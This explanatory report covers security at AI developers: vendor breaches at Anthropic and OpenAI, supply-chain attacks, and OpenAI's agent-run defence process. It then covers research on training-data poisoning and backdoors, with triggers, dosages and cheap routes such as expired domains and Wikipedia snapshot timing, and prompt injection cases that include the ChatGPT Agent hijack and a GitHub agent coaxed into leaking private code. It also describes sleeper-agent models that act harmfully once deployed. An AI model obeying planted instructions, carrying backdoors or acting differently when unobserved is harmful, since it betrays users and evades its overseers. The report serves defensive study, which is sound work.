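Cathedral Systems is a start-up founded in 2026 by former staff of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office. Its researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents to target products that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales and administration. In less than 12 hours the agents found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia. Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in early October,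 and The Washington Post made them public on 26 October. The 12 hours cited in headlines don't include the days of failed attempts, which are a mildly good sign for the security of the software that Anthropic writes itself.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. These held contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. It did not rule out access to employees' Slack messages, so its statement does not contradict Cathedral's most damaging claim. A discussion of an unreleased model could contain the kind of research insight that fits in a very small file.

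The companies disagree about how Cathedral behaved and how much its findings matter. Anthropic says its monitoring noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and it switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed repairs. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the bounty rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data, in line with industry practice.

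Cathedral and Anthropic both have money at stake. Cathedral sells AI security services, has contracts with three federal agencies and is worth $1.4 billion. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) calls an alarming report the company's best sales brochure. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public only hours before the story appeared, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*.

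Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. He called them serious and said that Anthropic could have done much better with its outside suppliers, but that connecting such products safely is a problem for the whole industry. Other security researchers described a basic failure of maintenance and said the attack was unsophisticated.

An unnamed Trump administration official said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, Chinese hackers might not be far behind. TechRadar objects to that description in *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, because Cathedral's founders include a former chief data officer of the Pentagon. The official's inference is still reasonable, because a state could hire people at least as experienced.

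Based on these cases and the recorder at OpenAI, Infobae describes each AI developer as two companies. One guards its models in something like a vault, while the other pays salaries and holds meetings using the same products as ordinary businesses. This explains why intruders could read about models without reaching them. But the two are less separate than Infobae suggests, because Hacktron started on a public forum and got into the code repository.

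### How a poisoned software package gets in

The flaws Hacktron and Cathedral exploited in other companies' products were apparently accidental. An attacker can also plant harmful code in such a product, which is called a software supply-chain attack.

Programmers build most software partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries. One package often depends on many others, so an engineer who installs a tool for drawing charts may also install dozens of packages written by strangers. An attacker who steals a publisher's login, or tampers with the system that prepares new releases, can publish a malicious version under the trusted name. The engineer's computer then downloads it as a routine update. Some packages run code during installation, so the attack can start before anyone uses the package.

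The harmful code runs with the engineer's permissions. It typically searches the computer for passwords and access keys and sends them to the attacker. If it finds keys for publishing packages, it can add itself to the engineer's own packages and spread to everyone who installs them.

OpenAI published a report on an attack of this type, known as "Mini Shai-Hulud". It struck in May 2026 through TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building web applications. The name refers to Shai-Hulud, a self-copying program that spread through a large public registry in September 2025.

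After any such attack, the company has to delete the package, assume that the attacker copied every secret the infected computer could read, and replace them all. These secrets may include the certificates that prove an app comes from the company. If someone steals a certificate, the company has to cancel it and sign its apps again with a new one, and customers may have to install an update.

Poisoned packages and poisoned training data both reach a developer through outside channels it trusts, but a package acts on the computer where it runs, while the data affects the model. A security team can search for a poisoned package by name and version, remove it and change any keys it may have stolen. Poisoned data is much harder to find and undo. A package that stole the keys to a store of training data could also let an attacker poison that data.

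A common defence against poisoned packages is to wait a few days before installing any new version, so that other people discover any problems first. But waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, so companies usually install security fixes immediately and delay everything else. That rule would not have protected OpenAI's forum, because nobody had marked the correction to the decoder as a security fix.

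### OpenAI's Defense Factory

AI helped outside researchers break into OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI now uses AI to find and fix flaws in its own systems. This work both uses AI for security and helps secure AI.

In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking abilities. AI now sorts almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person sees them. Brockman also asked a publicly available model to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour, though he thought many were probably harmless on their own. A small personal site is a much easier test than a company with hundreds of connected systems.

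OpenAI tried the harder version in an internal security sprint it called a "code red". OpenAI says it involved more than 250 people, covered over 100 service areas and took priority over everything except critical business operations. A quarter of OpenAI's product engineers took part, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*. Staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The sprint grew into what OpenAI calls the Defense Factory, a continuous process in which agents do most of the routine work. All the figures below are OpenAI's own.

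| Step | What happens | Self-reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Agents list the company's systems, scan code and look for routes an attacker could take. Reports from older tools join the same list. | No total given |
| Sorting | Agents merge duplicates, rank problems by severity and try to reproduce each one in a temporary, isolated copy of the system. | 37% were duplicates; agents reproduced 19.5%; 0.81% false positives after this test |
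| Assigning | Agents match each problem to the team responsible, and people handle unclear cases. | 90.6% of assignments accepted |
| Patching | Codex writes a fix and tests it against a running copy. A person reviews important changes. | 0.53% of fixes later undone |
| Retesting | The company checks that the repaired version is running and that the attack no longer works. | No figure given |

The sorting figures are the most informative because automatic scanners often produce so many false alarms that engineers stop reading the reports. If 0.81% of the problems that pass the test are false, engineers who receive 1,000 reports will waste time on about eight. The findings outside the 19.5% were not necessarily wrong, because the agents could not always set up a working copy of the system to test. OpenAI had to change the process so that it distinguished a flaw that did not exist from a test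 that did not run.

None of these figures measures how many flaws the agents missed, and those matter most against an attacker. OpenAI could estimate this number by hiding known flaws in a copy of its systems and counting how many the agents find. The 0.53% figure is also weak evidence of security, since a fix can stay in place without correcting the flaw.

Retesting seems to be the least finished step. Follow-up checks showed that some approved fixes were not yet running on all of the company's machines. OpenAI has since expanded these checks, but when it published the figures it had not let the system reopen cases automatically, because it was still working out how to allow for normal delays. In its description of the workflow, OpenAI calls the final check on deployed fixes "proposed".

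The Defense Factory also creates new security risks, because its agents need access to code and keys, and its records list flaws that OpenAI has confirmed but not yet repaired. That list would be very useful to an intruder. OpenAI's design addresses some of these risks by managing keys centrally, monitoring the agents and discarding each test environment after use.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in reporting good results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) reports that the company now offers customers a preview of the Defense Factory, along with agents that attack a customer's web applications and check whether the repairs work.

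On 2 November OpenAI announced it was preparing another sprint, this time with Cathedral. Cathedral's researchers will work with OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's models to attack the company's systems. They could find weaknesses that OpenAI's teams overlook, though as partners they may be less free to publish embarrassing results than they were at Anthropic. OpenAI had published no results when Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026) reported the plan.

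OpenAI also raised its bug bounties. It now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or the API, and up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional one. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a flaw that lets someone take over an account with a single click earns $51,577, about eight times what Hacktron received. Higher payments give researchers more reason to report a flaw instead of selling it, but they help only if the programme covers the systems that attackers would use.

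### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

OpenAI claims that defenders have two advantages: they can give agents direct access to their own code and use the most advanced models before attackers get comparable open-weight ones. Developers also have large amounts of computing power to search for vulnerabilities. The traditional reply is that an attacker needs only one vulnerability, so a defender has to fix them all.

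A simple model shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose a company has *n* flaws, any of which would let an attacker in. The defender finds and fixes each with probability *d*, and the attacker finds each remaining flaw with probability *a*. If these events are independent, the attacker's chance of finding at least one way in is

1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^*n*

With 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

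| Share of flaws the defender fixes | Attacker finds 5% of the rest | Attacker finds 10% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 39% | 63% |
| 95% | 22% | 39% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why even a large improvement in defense may not be enough. A company that fixes 90% of its flaws still has a 39% chance of a break-in. If a better model then doubles the attacker's success rate, the company has to halve the number of flaws it misses to keep its risk from rising.

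The formula is too pessimistic in two ways. It treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated, but if both use similar models, they probably tend to find the same flaws. A defender who searches first would remove many of the flaws an attacker was likely to find. The formula also assumes that a single flaw is enough. Hacktron needed two, and fixing either one would have broken its route to the repository. If an attacker must get past two independent barriers and has a 39% chance at each, the chance of passing both is about 16%. Brockman wants OpenAI's systems to work this way, so that several protections must fail together before anything catastrophic happens. AI weakens this defence somewhat, because agents are getting better at combining small flaws into one attack.

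The break-ins also show the limits of both advantages that OpenAI claims. Access to its own code gave OpenAI no advantage in checking the forum's picture decoder, which was open source, so attackers could read it too. Anthropic may not have been able to inspect the code of the business products that Cathedral's agents got through, since companies often buy such products without the source code. A customer without the code has to wait for the supplier to find and fix the flaw.

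The head start also depends on attackers using open-weight models. Hacktron used a leading commercial model, with its developer's permission to use it for security work. A criminal would have to get that permission by deception, take over an approved researcher's account or get around the restrictions on the ordinary version. The head start therefore depends partly on how well AI companies screen their customers.

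Any head start is short. Brockman estimated that the best open-weight models are only a few months behind in hacking ability. A company that finds a flaw with the newest model but takes six months to install the fix everywhere may get no benefit from finding it first. The gap between approving fixes and installing them therefore matters more than how many problems OpenAI's agents can find.

In the longer term, AI could reduce the number of flaws in the first place. OpenAI is training models to write more secure code. Brockman also expects their mathematical ability to help with formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. In the model above, cutting the number of flaws from 100 to 10 helps about as much as raising the share the defender fixes from 90% to 99%. But a proof covers only what the specification includes. Two programs can each work correctly and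 still be unsafe together if someone connects them badly, and rootxharsh and colleagues describe the sign-in flaw at OpenAI as a misconfiguration.

AI therefore probably favours a developer in code it owns and can update quickly, but helps it much less with products supplied by other companies. On 6 November OpenAI announced a separate partnership with Hacktron, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Hacktron's chief executive, Zayne Zhang, says the researchers will prioritise the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services.

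## The 250-document data-poisoning experiment

Poisoned training data is harder to undo than a poisoned software package, but for years the main reassurance was that an attacker would need so much of it. Researchers usually expressed the amount as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so to reach the same share an attacker would eventually have to write a very large number of documents.

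Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that belief by poisoning models of different sizes. About 250 documents were enough to poison every model they tested. Most of the team came from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

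### Four model sizes and one number

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

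Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until it encountered the trigger, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could test for it during training, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests shows up only after the developer has taught the model to refuse them.

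To measure the attack's success, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, as a number of equally likely next tokens. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

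The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The smallest model was normally trained on 12 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share 0.0035%. The last column below shows how many such documents an attacker would have to plant to reach 0.1%, the share that earlier experiments used.

| Model weights | Tokens of training text | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
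|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The largest model was trained on almost 22 times as much text as the smallest, so poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of its training data, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. If success had depended on that share, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to get the same result on the largest model.

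The number of poisoned documents needed probably stays about the same as models grow because two effects roughly cancel out. A larger model trains on more clean text between poisoned documents, but it also learns more from each example. Clean text does little to weaken the backdoor because it rarely contains the trigger. Collecting more of the web therefore gives attackers more places to plant documents without raising the number they need.

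Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they added a backdoor partway through the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. The backdoor switches the model from English to German. Whether it worked again depended on the number of poisoned examples, though more were needed when they were bunched together.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on a much smaller set of chosen examples. This backdoor was more dangerous, because Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

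*S* = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

Here *S* is the attack's success rate, *n* the number of training examples and *b* the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an attacker who wants a 50% success rate needs about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results, so the finding that this number grows slowly with the size of the set is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

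### From gibberish to harmful actions

The backdoor in the study made models produce gibberish, which is less harmful than stealing data. Anthropic described the study as covering "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The largest model tested was also small by current standards. Brown and colleagues assumed that a model like GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights, nearly 140 times as many. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex routine for stealing data.

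A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues, a group that included Anthropic researchers and two researchers from the 250-document study, tested a harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They wanted an agent to download and run a program from the attacker's web address whenever it met the trigger. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so one simple learned command gives continuing control over the victim's computer.

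The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then trained every model further without poison, using example conversations, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One trigger was a row of ten rare East Asian full stops, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". An agent working on Anthropic's computers could encounter such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not need access to those computers.

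| Model weights | Success with the company-name trigger | Success with the rare-symbol trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the harmful command in at least one of 32 tries. This scoring is generous, since an agent that misbehaved in only 2% of tries would still have a 48% chance of doing so at least once in 32. Hu and colleagues defend the measure on the grounds that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

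The form of the poison mattered as much as the size of the model. Documents that showed a sample conversation in which an assistant obeyed the trigger achieved only 3.2% with the company-name trigger on the largest model. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a programmer's note about a routine repair. Hu and colleagues think that the model learns a habit from sample conversations, which clean conversations can overwrite, but learns a belief from statements that later training never contradicts.

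This attack used far more than 250 documents. The full dose, 0.1% of the training text, was about 500,000. With 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in a matching run at the full dose. The 1.4% is a rough figure, because the researchers tried each low dose only once and only with the weaker, rare-symbol trigger, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%. All three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment shows that larger models were easier to poison but does not test whether the required number of documents stays constant as the training set grows.

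The evidence on that point is better for later training stages. In 161 training runs for *SilentCall* (2026), researchers tried to teach an agent with 4 billion weights to make hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, however little clean data was mixed in, and success became common from about 1,000. Adding clean data helped the attacker, because agents trained mostly on poisoned examples tended to misbehave even without the trigger, which would have exposed the backdoor. For reinforcement learning, *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that 200 poisoned tasks were enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the training set.

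The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor varies widely. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 15 examples reliably planted one in a model with 7 billion weights, while a model with 1.5 billion needed 23. But in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a simple trigger phrase took between 640 and 896 examples to work fully on a version of the same 7-billion-weight model. Training settings probably explain part of the gap. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting the learning rate (how far each example moves the weights) to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

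An attack can also fail because its trigger is too complex. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), researchers trained models to react only when several strings appeared together. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 poisoned examples, and with ten strings, most did. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one behaviour and one set of conditions. The finding that a larger clean data set gives little protection has held up better, although nobody has tested it on a model as large as those leading companies now train.

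### How poison reaches the training data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed two ways an attacker could get data into a training set with little skill or money.

The first method exploits pages that change after someone has listed them. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures itself, perhaps years later. In the meantime some of the domain names expire, and anyone can buy them and put up different pictures. In 2023 an attacker could have gained control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures, for $60. Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains and, without serving any poisoned pictures, counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had used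 the method maliciously.

The second way is to edit Wikipedia just before it takes one of the regular snapshots that it asks developers to use instead of copying the live site. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit captured in a snapshot stays there permanently. The snapshot program visited articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict, usually to within about half an hour, when it would reach each one. They estimated that about 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot. At that rate, an attacker would need around 3,800 edits to place 250 poisoned articles. The estimate leaves out account blocks. Thousands of gibberish edits would surely lead to blocks, but poison written as ordinary prose might attract less attention.

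Six of the image collections have since begun publishing a fingerprint of each picture so that developers can detect a swap, and Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, has acknowledged the timing problem. However, three newer collections came out without fingerprints. The 250-document result also makes the old estimates more worrying. Carlini and colleagues measured what share of a data set an attacker could control, because that seemed to be what mattered, but controlling a few hundred documents is much easier.

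Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an even simpler route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They simulated the attack on stored copies of real pages and estimated the chance that a comment would reach the training data:

- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- Of the comments planted on those pages, 71.9% survived when software extracted the text.
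- Of the pages that still contained the comment, 5.5% passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying these together gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 of them to get 250 into the training set. Most attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, which a program could manage. The calculation holds only if the sites accept comments from a program and the developer's software later visits those sites. Graf and colleagues tested neither condition on live sites.

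The comparison with 250 documents also makes poisoning look easier than the evidence supports. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 9,400 words, while the original experiment used 420,000 tokens. Nobody has shown that so little text would be enough. Online advertisements also put a stranger's material on many pages, but they turned out to be useless for poisoning because their content doesn't appear in the extracted text.

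Developers also pay outside contractors to write examples for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors, but researchers have studied this route much less than the public web. The small number of poisoned examples needed makes it a concern, since one productive worker could write several hundred examples and a data vendor could supply many more.

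An attacker could also plant a backdoor through reinforcement-learning tasks that a developer buys. Each task has a problem and an automatic check that rewards a correct answer. In the attack described in *Backdoors in RLVR*, the attacker alters only the problems. The model learns that when a trigger is present, it can solve the task and earn the reward only while producing a harmful answer. The checks still work properly, so a developer who inspected only the checks would find nothing wrong. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a related attack in robotics, where the supplier of a training simulator can plant a backdoor without seeing or changing the rewards. The backdoor carried over to real robots. Language models also train in environments that other companies build, but no one has shown that this attack works on language models.

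An insider can avoid most of these obstacles. Someone who can write to the training store can add documents after the filters have run and may be able to choose when the model sees them. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, poison at the beginning mostly wore off, while 100 or more poisoned examples at the end worked well unless the learning rate had already dropped too low. Carlini and colleagues assume that everyone who compiles and distributes the data is honest, so their defences do not address insiders.

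### Checking the data

One defence is to record where each document came from and when. If a source turns out to be malicious, the developer can find and remove everything that came from it. But a web address is weak evidence of who wrote the text. A respected newspaper's page can include a stranger's comment, and an expired domain keeps its old reputation under a new owner. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. These measures would make it harder to poison training data through comments, though on a discussion forum the comments are the useful part.

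The image collections adopted file hashes, which act as fingerprints, to detect pictures that change after listing. A developer computes the hash of each downloaded picture and discards the picture if its hash differs from the one originally recorded. This stops the expired-domain attack completely, but it also discards pictures that someone has only resized. Of 3.3 million pictures in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched. The check also doesn't catch poison that was there from the start, including poison in a stored copy of the web that a developer uses for offline training.

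An easier remedy for Wikipedia's timing problem would be for the compilers to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators made in that time. This would catch about 90% of the edits that moderators eventually reverse, compared with about 50% for a five-minute delay. It works only if a moderator can recognise the edit as malicious.

Filtering relies on recognising poison by its content. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training sets, so they did not test whether pages ending in random tokens would get past a developer's filters. Graf and colleagues found that adding a step in which a model rewrites web text removed this kind of poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. Ordinary quality filters also let planted comments through nearly as often as natural ones. The programmer's notes that Hu and colleagues used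 would be even harder to catch, because they look like millions of legitimate documents.

The small number of documents needed makes filtering harder. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents still lets 250 through if the attacker plants 25,000. A developer can discard some clean text to be safe, but people can't read everything a filter flags. In a collection of a billion documents, a filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise a million false alarms.

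*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* gives a small example of the problem. Researchers planted a hidden loyalty in a model and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate the training examples for signs of it. When poison made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were poisoned. At about 3%, one of the three examples with the highest rating was poisoned. These counts are tiny, but poison on the web would be thousands of times more diluted than in this test.

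### Checking the model

Later safety training may not remove the effect of poison that gets through. The best-known evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes how their models behaved helpfully in testing but turned harmful when the context, such as the current year in their instructions, suggested that they were in real use. The backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned privately before answering. But the researchers had fine-tuned the behaviour into the models, which is a much stronger intervention than planting pages on the web.

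Souly and colleagues got more reassuring results in their own test, in which they trained their language-switching models to answer German questions in English as a stand-in for safety training. The backdoor almost disappeared from Pythia, and 100 such examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. However, this training targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, and a developer may not know which behaviour to correct.

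The 2026 studies reached opposite results on whether larger models retain more of the poisoning after clean training. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to prefer one brand over another. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the poison shifted the preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning, and larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more. In their largest model, the company-name trigger worked 92.0% of the time after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. The difference is probably due to the type of behaviour. A general preference affects many ordinary answers, so ordinary training can change it, while a rule about one rare situation may never come up in training. If so, safety training is least effective against backdoors with rare triggers, which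 are also the hardest to notice.

A developer can also search a finished model for backdoors, but normal testing is unlikely to find one. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ability tests and almost never issued the harmful command without the trigger. When auditors could only question the models with hidden loyalties, they detected the loyalty at most 3.3% of the time.

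Looking inside the model gives better clues. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) was tried on a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" in capitals between two vertical bars. It pointed to phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases set off the backdoor, so an investigator would have a rough idea of the trigger but would still have to find its exact form.

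Finding a backdoor is also easier than removing it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. They could use a model's internal activity to identify almost perfectly which prompts contained the trigger. But when they switched off the parts that reacted to it most reliably, the model usually still changed language. They also knew the trigger in advance, which a developer looking for an unknown backdoor would not.

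Because neither the data nor the model can be guaranteed clean, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them. Whatever the trigger, their agent has to issue a command that downloads and runs a program, and a sandbox, a list of permitted commands or a person's approval can block that command. These checks would work less well against a coding agent that wrote subtle flaws into a company's software, since there would be no single command to block. Hubinger and colleagues produced that behaviour through deliberate fine-tuning, but it is still unknown whether an attacker could produce it by poisoning web pages.

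## The ChatGPT Agent hijack and prompt injection inside a developer's company

Prompt injection can work on a finished model whose weights are sound, and it takes effect as soon as an agent reads the attacker's text, whereas an attacker who plants instructions in training data may wait months for a model that has learned them. In July 2025 a US government team combined prompt injection with two ordinary software flaws to take control of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. AI developers also run agents on their own code and servers, so they face the same attack as their customers.

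### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. The sequence usually begins with the developer's standing rules, followed by the user's request and then whatever the agent's tools return, such as a web page or a file. Markers separate these parts, but the markers are tokens too, and nothing outside the model enforces them. The model chooses each next word based on the whole sequence, so a sentence on a web page can affect its choice in the same way as a sentence from the user.

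A model trained to ignore every instruction in a document would be useless for most work. A coding agent, for example, often has to follow instructions in a project guide to run certain tests. It has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and an attacker writes instructions that appear to do so.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a calendar app that shows the wrong date. The bug report is public, and a stranger has added a comment saying that automated tools must also change the app's welcome message to "Happy birthday, Gerald". When the agent opens the report, the comment becomes part of its input, along with the engineer's request. The agent fixes the date and then changes the welcome message. The stranger didn't need to break into anything, because the stranger was allowed to comment and the agent was allowed to edit the app. The engineer would probably notice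 the new message when reviewing the change. But if the comment had told the agent to send a file to an outside address, the agent might have sent it before any review.

This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in material the agent reads. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the instruction. Developers report the two separately, and the indirect kind matters more for agents working inside a company.

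### The ChatGPT Agent test

The team that took over ChatGPT Agent came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and was working with OpenAI to find weaknesses in the product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new software flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

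CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections in the product blocked them. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with an agent hijack. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws.

OpenAI did not give the technical details, but a hypothetical case shows how a flaw that attackers can't use on its own can become dangerous. Suppose a program on the agent's machine obeys commands without a password, but only if they come from that same machine. A tester might rate the flaw as harmless because an outsider can't reach the program. But if a web page can persuade the agent to send the command, the outsider can exploit the flaw through the agent.

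Security teams usually fix the most serious flaws first and those that nobody can exploit last, which is a mistake if a hijacked agent can supply the step an attacker lacks. This mistake could occur in OpenAI's Defense Factory, where agents sort reported flaws partly by trying to reproduce each one in an isolated copy of the system. A flaw that works only with a hijacked agent might fail that test unless the copy includes a hijacked agent.

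The technology news site VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT Agent stopped 95% of documented attacks, but CAISI's attack was new. OpenAI's quick repair is less reassuring about prompt injection than about software flaws, because programmers can fix a software flaw in a day but have no comparable patch for a model's tendency to follow planted text.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* describes a later case involving an ordinary web flaw. Zenity Labs, a security company, found that a single phishing message could trick an employee into starting an agent inside the employer's ChatGPT workspace. The attacker could control this agent remotely without the employee seeing it, and would not have needed to mislead an existing agent.

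### Agents inside the company

An AI developer's agents can have nearly the same permissions as an employee, and they read a lot of text written by outsiders. An agent fixing a program may open a software package's documentation, search the web for an error message and read customers' support tickets. An attacker who can't reach the company's code or training cluster may still be able to submit a ticket that an agent will read.

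Cross (2026), in *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub*, reports that researchers at Noma Security demonstrated this in July 2026 on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service. They found the flaw in GitHub's own system for running agents. A stranger without an account at the victim organisation could post a bug report in one of its public repositories and get the agent to reveal code from its private ones. The agent refused at first but complied when the researchers added the word "Additionally". The affected workflow could read every repository in the organisation, so one successful injection exposed all of them. Limiting the agent to the public repository would have kept the private code safe even if it obeyed the stranger.

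Developers' coding agents have had similar problems. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which a repository that looked clean put users of Anthropic's Claude Code at risk of losing their passwords and control of their computers. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reports that researchers found the same flaw in four developers' coding agents. A shared flaw is a particular problem for companies that use several agents in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes.

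These cases come from researchers, so they show that the attacks work but not how often anyone has used them. A developer whose internal agents followed a planted instruction might never find out, and if it did, it might not disclose the incident.

An agent can also leak data without any attacker. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes agents that had to show reviewers that a repair worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through a browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some put the screenshots in public repositories. The security company Glow Labs found images from more than 300 organisations, including a leading AI developer that it did not name. In 93% of cases the repositories were under employees' own usernames, where an employer's security team is less likely to look.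 Since agents have published internal images while doing ordinary tasks, an attacker may not need a very persuasive instruction to make them do so.

### How OpenAI runs Codex

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, describes the limits OpenAI places on its own coding agents. It does not discuss prompt injection, but most of these limits would reduce the damage from it.

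Codex works in a sandbox that determines where it can write files and whether it can use the network. This sandbox confines an agent doing a job for an engineer, which is a different task from confining a model during training. Codex has to ask for approval before doing anything outside the sandbox. Administrators set the main requirements centrally, and engineers can't override them.

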